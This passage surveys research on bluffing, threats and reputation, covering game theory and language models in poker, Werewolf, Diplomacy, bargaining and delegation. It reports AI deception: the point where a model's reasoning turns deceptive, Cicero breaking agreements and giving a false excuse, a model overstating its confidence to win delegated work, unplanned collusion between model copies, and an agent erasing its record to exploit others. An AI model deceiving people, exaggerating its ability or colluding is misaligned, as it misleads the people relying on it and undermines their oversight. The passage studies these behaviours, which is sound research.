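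Such errors may come partly from the text that models learn from. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) points out that people writing about poker usually explain why one action was best for one hand. But equilibrium play depends on how often a player takes each action across all the hands they might hold.

Wang and colleagues produced short poker rules for language models, using a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. Each rule compares a hand with a similar one that the program plays differently, and identifies the difference that matters. In one case, GPT-5.5 favored folding a ten and a nine when the shared cards were an eight, a six and a five. The program never folds that hand, because a seven would complete the best possible straight. Given the rule, GPT-5.5 moved most of its probability to calling and raising.

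Across eight set-ups with models including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemini 3.1, the rules cut the average error in each action's probability from 21 percentage points to 10. Giving the models the program's raw numbers without a rule increased the error to 26. The method needs the program to analyse each hand first, so it does not enable a language model to play independently. The models also only stated probabilities, which Foster's results suggest is the easier half of the task.

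Models can also fail to act on what they have worked out about an opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes (simple statistical models) on the internal activity of three open language models during games that included a larger version of Kuhn poker. The probes estimated an opponent's hidden card more accurately than the language models did when asked directly. Acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, but adding those estimates to the prompt did not consistently help.

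In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a cruder version of this gap in older models. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. Training on expert reasoning made models sound more professional without making them competitive, so Dai and colleagues let a model call a poker solver instead, which worked much better. This is probably the sensible approach if the aim is just an agent that bluffs well, but a company that wants to know how its model will behave in a negotiation has no such solver.

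### Bluffing in words

Players in the party game Werewolf bluff by talking, whereas a poker bluff is a bet that the opponent cannot ask the player to explain. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 eight-player games of Werewolf. Two players are werewolves, who know each other and kill a player every night. The other six are villagers, including a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect someone from the werewolves. By day the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win if they expel both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

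Under the usual rules, the villagers had a simple winning plan. The seer announced its role at once, and the doctor protected it every night. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats, the villagers won 73% of games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed several rules, including adding a ban on protecting the same player two nights running, and the villagers' win rate fell to 57%. Speaking up now put the seer at risk, so players had more to gain from concealment.

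Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received the highest ratings and did well as both werewolves and villagers. GPT-5 mini had the lowest overall rating and was weak in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the seer, who has to convince others of something true without becoming the next victim. Gemini 3 Pro had lost money at poker, so skill at one kind of bluffing did not carry over to the other. The ratings are based on who won, so they do not measure how often a model lied or how often others believed it. A werewolf can win by staying quiet while the villagers accuse one another.

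In Liar's Poker, which Wall Street traders used to play with the serial numbers on banknotes, players bluff in words with something at stake. Each player sees only their own digits and bids on how many of a digit all the players hold together, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can make one new bid, and then the players count. Counterfactual regret minimisation is hard to use in games of this type. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Dudo, a similar dice game, each extra die multiplies the computing time for a round of practice by almost 100.

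Dewey and colleagues therefore trained a neural network called Solly by self-play, using a method that does not search the whole game. They tested it on small versions of the game with three or five digits per player. Against former Wall Street players, it won 48%, 55% and 54% of hands in three formats. They call this elite human level, but each figure comes from only 100 hands, so Solly could be somewhat better or worse than its opponents. Solly used the extra bid in 33% of three-player hands, while the humans used it in 8%. As in poker, self-play led to more bluffing than experienced players thought wise.

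Solly also won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Both models chose bids by estimating the odds, did not bluff, and generally took other players' bids at face value, which made them easy to read. When two copies of o3 played with Solly, the copy that moved after the other o3 and before Solly made a profit, apparently because the other copy's bids revealed that copy's digits. The two effectively colluded without agreeing to. Dewey and colleagues later showed newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities that Solly would use at each decision. Most played better with this help, and some then beat Solly.

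### When a model turns to deception

Some verbal bluffs are lies, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers leaves a record of how it reached them. Comparing an agent's plan with its announcement can show that it meant to deceive before it spoke, but not when it decided to. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for that moment in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

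Merrill and Srivastava cut off a model's reasoning after a given sentence, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how many of the endings were deceptive. Repeating this at different sentences shows how the chance of deception changes as the reasoning goes on. If a single sentence raises the chance by more than 30 percentage points, they treat it as a point of commitment. Their five settings were a maze, investment advice, a used-car sale, a job negotiation and the card game Bluff, in which a player lays cards face down and announces their rank. No prompt asked for deception, but the model could gain from it in each setting.

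| | Deceptive cases with a point of commitment | Average position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58% | 67% of the way through |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 41% | 58% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16% | 57% |

When the chance of deception rose sharply, it usually did so in the second half of the reasoning. For three of the four models, most deceptive cases had no sharp rise. In those cases, the chance may have risen gradually or been high from the start. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the same model was sometimes honest, so their method leaves out those in which a model always deceives.

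People could also see the turns. When they read the reasoning up to just before the point of commitment, a majority predicted deception in 26% of cases, and this rose to 79% when they also read the next sentence. But the wording differed so much between settings that a classifier trained on the words in four settings did little better than chance in the fifth. Classifiers that used the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of the text, did moderately well.

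Merrill and Srivastava also found groups of attention components, less than 10% of the total in each model, that help produce the deceptive sentence. They identified these components using only the Bluff setting, but replacing the components' activity with activity from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in the other settings. For one model, they also nudged the same components towards honesty while it wrote its next 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which reduced the share of deceptive endings from 63% to 52%.

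The "deception" labels can include honest mistakes. In the maze, where the guide earns more if the route is longer, any advice that is not on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model just misread the map. Bluff partly avoids this problem because the announced rank either matches the cards or does not, but a model that misreads its own hand could still make a false claim by mistake.

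## Reputation for carrying out threats

The weak incumbent in the entry game could not deter a lone entrant, because it would rather accommodate than fight. It might hope to do better with shops in twenty towns, each with one potential entrant, if the entrants decide in turn and can see what happened to earlier ones. Fighting an entrant lowers the incumbent's payoff in that town from 1 to −1, while each later entrant that stays away as a result raises its payoff in that town from 1 to 4. A price war in the first town would therefore increase the incumbent's total payoff if it kept even one later entrant out.

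In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Selten showed that backward induction rules this out. In the twentieth town the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates. A price war in the nineteenth town cannot change that, so it accommodates there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Milgrom and Roberts point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) that, by this reasoning, an entrant who has watched a price war in every earlier town should still expect a peaceful response. Selten did not think well-informed people would behave this way, and suggested that explaining their actual behavior required a theory of limited rationality.

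### A small doubt about the incumbent

Two papers from 1982 explain deterrence while still assuming that players are rational. Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption that the incumbent's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Under that assumption, no one can learn anything from past behaviour. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let the entrants suspect that the incumbent is tough and always fights.

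Let p be the chance that the incumbent is tough. As in the original game, a single entrant expects a payoff of 1 − 2p from entering and stays out only if p is above one half. Now suppose there are two entrants and p is below one half.

1. A weak incumbent accommodates the second entrant, which therefore enters unless it thinks the chance of facing a tough incumbent is at least one half.
2. If weak incumbents always fought the first entrant, a fight would reveal nothing. The second entrant would enter anyway, and the weak incumbent would have lost 2 for nothing.
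3. If weak incumbents never fought the first entrant, a fight would prove toughness. A weak incumbent could then spend 2 on a fight and gain 3 from the second entrant's absence. So in equilibrium it fights some of the time.
4. It fights just often enough to leave the second entrant indifferent, which means that half of the incumbents that fight must be tough. A weak incumbent therefore fights with probability p/(1 − p). If 20 of every 100 incumbents are tough, 20 of the 80 weak ones fight.
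5. After a fight, the second entrant stays out with probability r. Over the two towns, a weak incumbent that fights expects −1 + 4r + (1 − r) = 3r, and one that accommodates gets 2. It is indifferent when r is two thirds.
6. The first entrant meets a fight with probability 2p, half of it from tough incumbents and half from weak ones. It expects 1 − 4p from entering, so it stays out if p is above one quarter.

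| Chance that the incumbent is tough | Weak incumbent fights the first entrant | First entrant's expected payoff from entering | The same if it were the only entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 43% | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 67% | −0.6 | 0.2 |

When the chance is 30%, the first entrant stays out because it fears that a weak incumbent would fight just to look strong to the second entrant. The second entrant then has no new evidence about the incumbent, so it enters.

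Each additional entrant halves the threshold, so the first of n entrants stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ. With ten entrants to come, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough. With a hundred entrants and the same suspicion, the first 91 stay out and only the last nine might enter. A weak incumbent can then expect 373 in total, compared with 100 if everyone were certain it was weak.

This equilibrium depends on how entrants interpret a fight. Kreps and Wilson found other equilibria in which even tough incumbents accommodate entry, because entrants would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They set these aside as implausible.

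Paul Milgrom observed that every entrant might know the incumbent's payoffs, and so know that it is weak, but be unsure whether the others know. Each would then fear that the incumbent will fight to impress the others.

If the incumbent is also unsure about a rival that can enter repeatedly, both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson show that this leads to a war of attrition, in which two weak firms may fight at a loss. Milgrom and Roberts thought this closely matched the price wars between Folger's and Maxwell House coffee in the eastern United States.

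### How much a reputation guarantees

The chain-store result depends on what the entrants suspect about the incumbent. If they suspected only that it might always accommodate, they would all enter, as in Selten's argument. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a more general guarantee for a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and can see all earlier play. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that this player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, it then gets almost its Stackelberg payoff, or more, in every Nash equilibrium.

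*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains why few entrants will challenge an incumbent that always fights. An entrant comes in only if it thinks a fight is less than 50% likely, so each fight more than doubles later entrants' estimate of the chance that the incumbent is tough. If that estimate starts at one in a thousand, it can double at most nine times without exceeding 100%. At most nine entrants will therefore come in, and the losses from fighting them matter little to a patient incumbent.

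The original result applies to games in which both sides move at once. In the entry game, the entrant moves first, and if it stays out, nobody learns whether the incumbent would have fought. This doesn't hurt the incumbent, which wants the entrant to stay out. But a restaurant that customers avoid because they expect bad food can't show them that its food is good.

The incumbent also has to survive long enough to benefit from its reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that a player's actions can end early, as when a successful attack on a currency brings down the central bank defending it. A guarantee that allows for nine price wars is of little use to an incumbent that would go bankrupt after three.

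Wolitzky describes two further limits. When opponents observe actions imperfectly, a player with an excellent reputation can cheat occasionally and let them blame bad luck, but repeated cheating eventually wears the reputation away. The guarantee can also fail when both players are long-lived and equally patient, sometimes even if they want the same outcome.

### Why states might keep most threats honest

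A state that expects more disputes has a reason not to bluff in the current one. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, models diplomacy as cheap talk in an infinitely repeated game. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while, so it is less likely to get what it wants.

Suppose a state gains 2 if it bluffs successfully over a minor issue, and opponents call one bluff in four. If caught, it expects nobody to believe it in its next two serious disputes, each of which it could otherwise have won with words alone for a gain of 5. Bluffing gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 on average and loses 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the state does better to concede the minor issue. If it expected only one serious dispute, the average loss would be 1.25 and it would bluff. Its threats are therefore believable only while it expects to rely on them in enough later disputes.

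Sartori's theory is about a reputation for honesty, whereas the chain store's reputation is for resolve. A state that openly says an island is not worth a war, and then gives it up, keeps its reputation for honesty but may damage its reputation for resolve.

Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, connect reputation with political institutions. If a reputation belongs to the leader rather than the country, voters have a reason to remove a leader who has been caught bluffing, since other states may believe the successor. It would then be rational for voters to impose audience costs. A new leader would also start without the predecessor's reputation, a prediction researchers can test.

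### Do states judge one another by past conduct?

Many leaders have thought that a reputation for carrying out threats deters future challenges. President Truman justified intervening in Korea by arguing that inaction would invite aggression elsewhere. In 1975 the Ford administration responded forcefully when Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, partly to show resolve after Vietnam.

Two books argue that such efforts are largely wasted. According to Jonathan Mercer (1996), leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances rather than character, so the adversary does not acquire a reputation for weakness. They do attribute firmness to character, so a reputation for resolve is possible. Daryl Press (2005) studied European politics in the 1930s and American decisions in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi or American leaders used opponents' past retreats to predict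 what they would do. The leaders
looked at military power and the interests at stake.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that past conduct is one way of judging how much a state cares about something, so interests are not an alternative to reputation. They also think Press looked at the wrong moment, because by the time a crisis begins, leaders have already absorbed the other side's record and are concentrating on new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister cited British conduct over Suez and Rhodesia as evidence that Britain would not respond with force. A historian who read only what Argentine officials said after the invasion would have found no direct sign of this reasoning.

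Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo examined which countries get challenged, using records of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. In their measure, either reputation faded to zero over ten years.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
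| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not in ten years (new territorial disputes only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

The second row is the best evidence for reputation, because onlookers seem to have drawn conclusions from a dispute that someone else had won. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new territorial challenges, so reputations seem to carry over more to similar disputes than to different ones. A change of leader made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that reputation resets with a new leader.

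Challenges follow retreats in these figures, but the retreats may not have caused them. A country may yield because it has recently weakened in ways the data don't capture, and others may challenge it for the same reason. The figure for territory may be so high partly because countries that have yielded land often have land that others want. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the result when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between pairs but not of recent decline. Mercer and Press may still be right about how leaders reason during a crisis.

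### Artificial agents with a record

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested how language models respond to the prospect of future dealings. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the models made 31,949 decisions. In most of the tournaments, two copies of each of two models played against ten simple programs, such as tit for tat. After each of the first four phases, the types of player that scored higher received more copies in the next phase.

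Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models were told what it was. With the usual payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, this chance determines whether cooperation can last. Against an opponent that cooperates until you defect and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns 12 on average and defecting throughout earns 8 if the chance of ending is 25%. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

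| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini responded as theory predicts and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16 in the last tournament shown. GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. In one match, its stated reasoning included the 75% chance that the game would end, but it cooperated anyway to build trust in case the game went on. In a separate tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini.

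Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that were small even at the time. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne reports similar "personalities" in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they played leaders in simulated nuclear crises.

The tournaments show how models treat a partner they may meet again, but they do not test reputation among onlookers, because each agent saw only the moves in its current match. Tewolde and colleagues gave newer models a record of how their opponents had treated others, and the models cooperated much less with this record than they did in repeated play with the same partner.

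A record is also harder to interpret if an agent's developer can replace the model behind it. Wolitzky describes a general model of a similar problem, in which a long-lived player's type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn. This chance keeps reputation effective, because opponents never become so sure of the player that it can cheat without consequence. It weakens the guarantee only modestly. With an initial suspicion of one in a thousand and a 1% chance of replacement each period, the guarantee allows for roughly 16 mistaken entrants instead of the nine allowed without replacement.

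Deleting an agent's record is more harmful. In another model that Wolitzky describes, opponents know only how recently a player last exploited someone, and cannot look back beyond a certain point. Once its visible record is clean, the player exploits them as much as it can, then slowly rebuilds their trust and exploits them again. An agent that could erase its history or open a new account would be similarly tempted.

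Copies of one model resemble the chain store's branches because one copy's behavior is evidence of how the others will behave. If one copy carried out a threat even though doing so left it worse off, the other copies' threats could become more credible. But copies can have different instructions and incentives, so it is uncertain how far one copy's behavior predicts another's. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and 2% in another, though its instructions differed only in the chance that the match would end.

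## Threats and bargaining between people and machines

An owner who wants to avoid a price war can delegate the decision to someone who would not mind one. Suppose the weak incumbent in the entry game hires a manager, promises a large bonus for driving out rivals, and lets the manager decide how to respond to entry. The manager would fight, so the entrant should stay out. Economists call this strategic delegation. Schelling saw the same logic in extortionists who hire sadists to collect their money.

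Like any commitment, this works only if the entrant knows about it and the owner cannot undo it. Suppose the entrant is 60% sure that the manager has this power, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner would step in after entry. It then puts the chance of a fight at 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, just under the 50% needed to keep it out, and enters. A machine could replace the manager and would not back down out of fear, but the entrant would still be unsure whether the machine was switched on and whether the owner could switch it off.

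### Automated nuclear threats

The most extreme version of this idea is to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Dead Hand system came close to this. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether full automation would make a threat more believable.

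In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other a computer launches automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO strike. In both versions British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on. The experiments therefore do not show whether people would believe a government that merely claimed to have automated its weapons.

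The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 UK Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
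| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first survey, the share of people strongly opposed to a NATO strike rose from 11% to 20%. The effect was weaker in the second survey, which left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

The Members of Parliament thought the automated threat was no more likely to be real, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If so, automating a threat can help the government that makes it, even when automation does not make the threat more believable. But that result comes from only 117 people, and all three studies asked about an imaginary crisis, so defying Putin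 had no real consequences.

### The risk of a false alarm

A machine that cannot back down from a threat also cannot detect that something is wrong. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts how a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that the system was malfunctioning because an attack with so few missiles made little sense and radar had not picked them up. A machine that launched on such a warning would have started a nuclear war.

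Keeping a person in charge of the machine reduces this danger less than one might hope. People often trust a computer's conclusions too readily, and the next officer in Petrov's position might too. The person may also have no time to step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes.

Fear of accidents can also weaken the threat by making compliance seem less safe. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO attacked and about 13 points if it did not. On average, attacking therefore added no more to the perceived danger under automation than when Putin kept control.

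Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might push the other side to back down. But backing down for that reason makes sense only if Russia would then switch the system off, and Putin's threat in the scenario did not include that promise. An automated threat needs such an assurance at least as much as an ordinary threat does.

### What people expect from a language model

People in the nuclear surveys judged a machine that follows a fixed rule. A language model can look more like an opponent that chooses its best move at each point, and such an opponent would not carry out the weak incumbent's threat. Whether a machine's threat seems credible may therefore depend on which kind of machine people think they face.

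Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied what people expect of LLM opponents using a guessing game for three players. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 33. A player who expects the others to reason the same way should guess about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

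The 72 students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4% against students to 15% (11 students) against the models. Of those 11, six expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

Both models in fact guessed 50. The students who guessed 0 were wrong about the models but would still have won, because two thirds of the average was then about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. Some of the shift may also have come from practice, because the students always played against people first. If the session that began with the human version of this game is excluded, the gap between the average guesses falls from 6 to 4 and is no longer statistically significant.

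People expect less cooperation from AI than from other people. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), about 2,900 participants rated AI slightly below people for trustworthiness and cooperation, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also acted on this belief in a trust game, where 73% trusted another person but only 62% did when an AI made that person's decision. In the ultimatum game, however, the lowest offer they would accept from an AI was almost the same as from a person (4.17 against 4.12), so the distrust hardly made them tougher bargainers.

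### Did Cicero keep its word?

People's beliefs about whether a machine is honest can differ sharply from how it behaves. The best-studied case is Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their agreements are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

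One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and chose its moves. A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, then wrote messages to fit those moves and the moves Cicero wanted the recipient to make. Filters removed messages that contradicted the plan or were strategically harmful. Even before filtering, experts judged 93% of a sample of messages consistent with the plan.

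This design left two gaps. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message and played the latest version, so a message could be accurate when sent but false by the time the players moved. Messages were also tied to Cicero's own plan only for the current turn. For later turns, they were based on moves from a model that imitated human players, so a promise of a long alliance was closer to a guess about what a person would do than to a statement of what Cicero would do.

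The dispute over Cicero's honesty partly reflects these gaps. *AI Deception* (2023) collects cases in which Cicero broke agreements, including one it describes as a commitment Cicero never intended to keep. Cicero also gave a plainly false excuse, involving a girlfriend, when a player asked where it had been. Checking its messages against its plan would not have caught this, because the excuse had nothing to do with moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, maintains that Cicero generally would not lie about what it was doing. The cases in *AI Deception* were selected, so they show that Cicero broke agreements but cannot establish how often.

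Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured this in 24 further games, of which Cicero won 20. Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero played the other countries. The people knew that a program was present, and most could eventually tell which opponents it controlled. They marked their own lies and the messages they thought were lies. A separate program compared promised moves with actual ones.

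| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | not measured | 7.1% |
| Messages the sender marked as a lie | not measured | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages with a broken promise about a move | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Suggestions that changed the recipient's planned move | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it seems to have broken fewer promises. Its suggestions changed their plans half as often as other people's did. But people were right about only five of the 162 messages from other people that they took for lies.

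The figures for broken promises are rough, because about half of the program's flags were mistakes. The program could also detect only broken promises about particular moves, so the comparison leaves out promises of alliance, where Cicero's design was weakest.

### Promises and threats in a repeated game

A newer experiment found much more trust in a machine's words. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money between March and June 2026. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. In each round, both players earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

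People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds if they could not talk to it, 84% if they could chat before the game, and 85% if they could chat before every round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, with or without a chat, so talking mainly changed what the people did. They believed its promises enough to act on them, and their trust was justified, since the person had almost always defected first when cooperation broke down.

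Another group chatted with a human partner before every round and cooperated about 8 points less than the group that chatted with the AI. The gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. The comparison is imperfect because people had three times as long to chat with the AI and the two groups played in different laboratories. Still, it provides no evidence that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person when they can talk to it.

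Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they then did. In conversations with the AI, players who said they would cooperate if the other did kept their word 94% to 98% of the time. When chat was available before every round, players who had threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat in only half of the 108 cases where the other player defected. Anwar and Georgalos describe the participants as keeping their promises but often bluffing when they made threats.

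Those figures combine the people and the AI, however, and the AI made most of the threats. With chat before every round, about 560 sets of messages contained a threat, and people wrote only about 14 of them. The 50% figure therefore probably reflects GPT-5.2's behavior more than people's.

A player that failed to carry out a threat may not have been bluffing either. With five rounds remaining on average, each player can expect 17 × 5 = 85 points if both defect for the rest of the game, but 150 if they return to cooperation. If the partner apologises in the next chat, both have good reason to forget the threat. When it could not talk, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds. It seems to have punished less reliably after threatening to do so than when it made no threats.

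People may also be more lenient with machines. Among people who could chat every round, an estimated 40% cooperated with GPT-5.2 regardless of what it did, compared with 15% with a human partner. Tit for tat was the most common strategy with human partners. The estimate for GPT-5.2 is uncertain because unconditional cooperation and tit for tat look identical until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection.

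### Bargaining styles

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with two kinds of artificial agent. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If you value blue chips at 20 cents and another player values them at 90, swapping one of your blue chips for a green one earns you 30 cents and the other player 40.

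The researchers then gave the same chips and values to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent estimates what the others' chips are worth to them, proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself, and updates its estimates when the others accept or refuse.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and many said they wanted to be fair. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and sometimes proposed trades that would have lost it money. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42% to 45% across the versions.

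The Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80%. They asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused. But they accepted any trade that left them even slightly better off, so none could credibly hold out for a larger share. This helps a group of such agents make more of the trades that benefit both sides, but a person who understood the rule could offer a Bayesian agent a single cent of profit and keep the rest.

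Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so the scores do not predict who would win if a person bargained with one of these agents. People who refuse unequal trades might thwart the Bayesian agents, and people who notice GPT-4o's generosity could exploit it.

The language models in that comparison date from 2024, but newer ones also struggle to bargain for an advantage. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could accurately work out what the other side valued, but this did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring agents to say what they wanted in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient.

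### Overstating confidence to get the job

A person who delegates work to an AI agent must decide whether to believe the agent's claims about its ability. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this as a signalling problem with a reputation at stake. Suppose a task is worth 10 to you. Doing it yourself costs 6 and always succeeds, while an agent charges 2 but may fail. Delegating is worth 10p − 2, where p is the agent's chance of success, and doing the task yourself is worth 4, so delegating is better if p is above 60%.

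The agent knows whether its chance of success is high, say 90%, or low, say 30%, and claims one or the other. If you hire it, it earns a fee even if it fails. Some agents are always honest, while others care only about fees. You learn how well an agent performs only if you hire it.

In a game with two tasks, honest reporting by every agent cannot be an equilibrium. If you expected honesty, you would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

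A fee-seeking agent claims high confidence every time if its reputation can survive a failure. If a failure would lose it the next job, exaggerating its confidence on a hard task guarantees the current fee but has a 70% chance of losing the next one. The agent still exaggerates every time unless the next fee matters to it at least 1.43 times as much as the current one, and even then it sometimes exaggerates.

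Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's position and told it the true chance of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that an agent should always exaggerate, the model did so 72% of the time. The model seems to have underestimated its credibility. It expected the user to accept a confident report 68% of the time in cases where the user always would.

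The model also exaggerated on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. Outside the game, it reported 82% confidence on average and answered 73% of the questions correctly. Inside the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also became less useful for spotting mistakes, because it was only 14 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, down from 28 outside the game.

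Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed every report would lose 68% of the possible gain from delegating because of the model's exaggeration on the simpler tasks. About 70% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the model exaggerated, because a confident report no longer reliably separates easy tasks from hard ones. The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule, so the results show how the model reports its confidence but not how readily real people would believe it.

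## Models of threats and bluffs in international crises

A government has the same reason to overstate its willingness to fight as an agent has to overstate its confidence. The other side cannot see the truth, so an exaggeration may bring a better deal. But if the other side guesses wrong, the two can end up in a war that leaves both worse off than a settlement they could have reached beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments would fight such a war.

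### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. A therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs, so higher costs leave more room for agreement.

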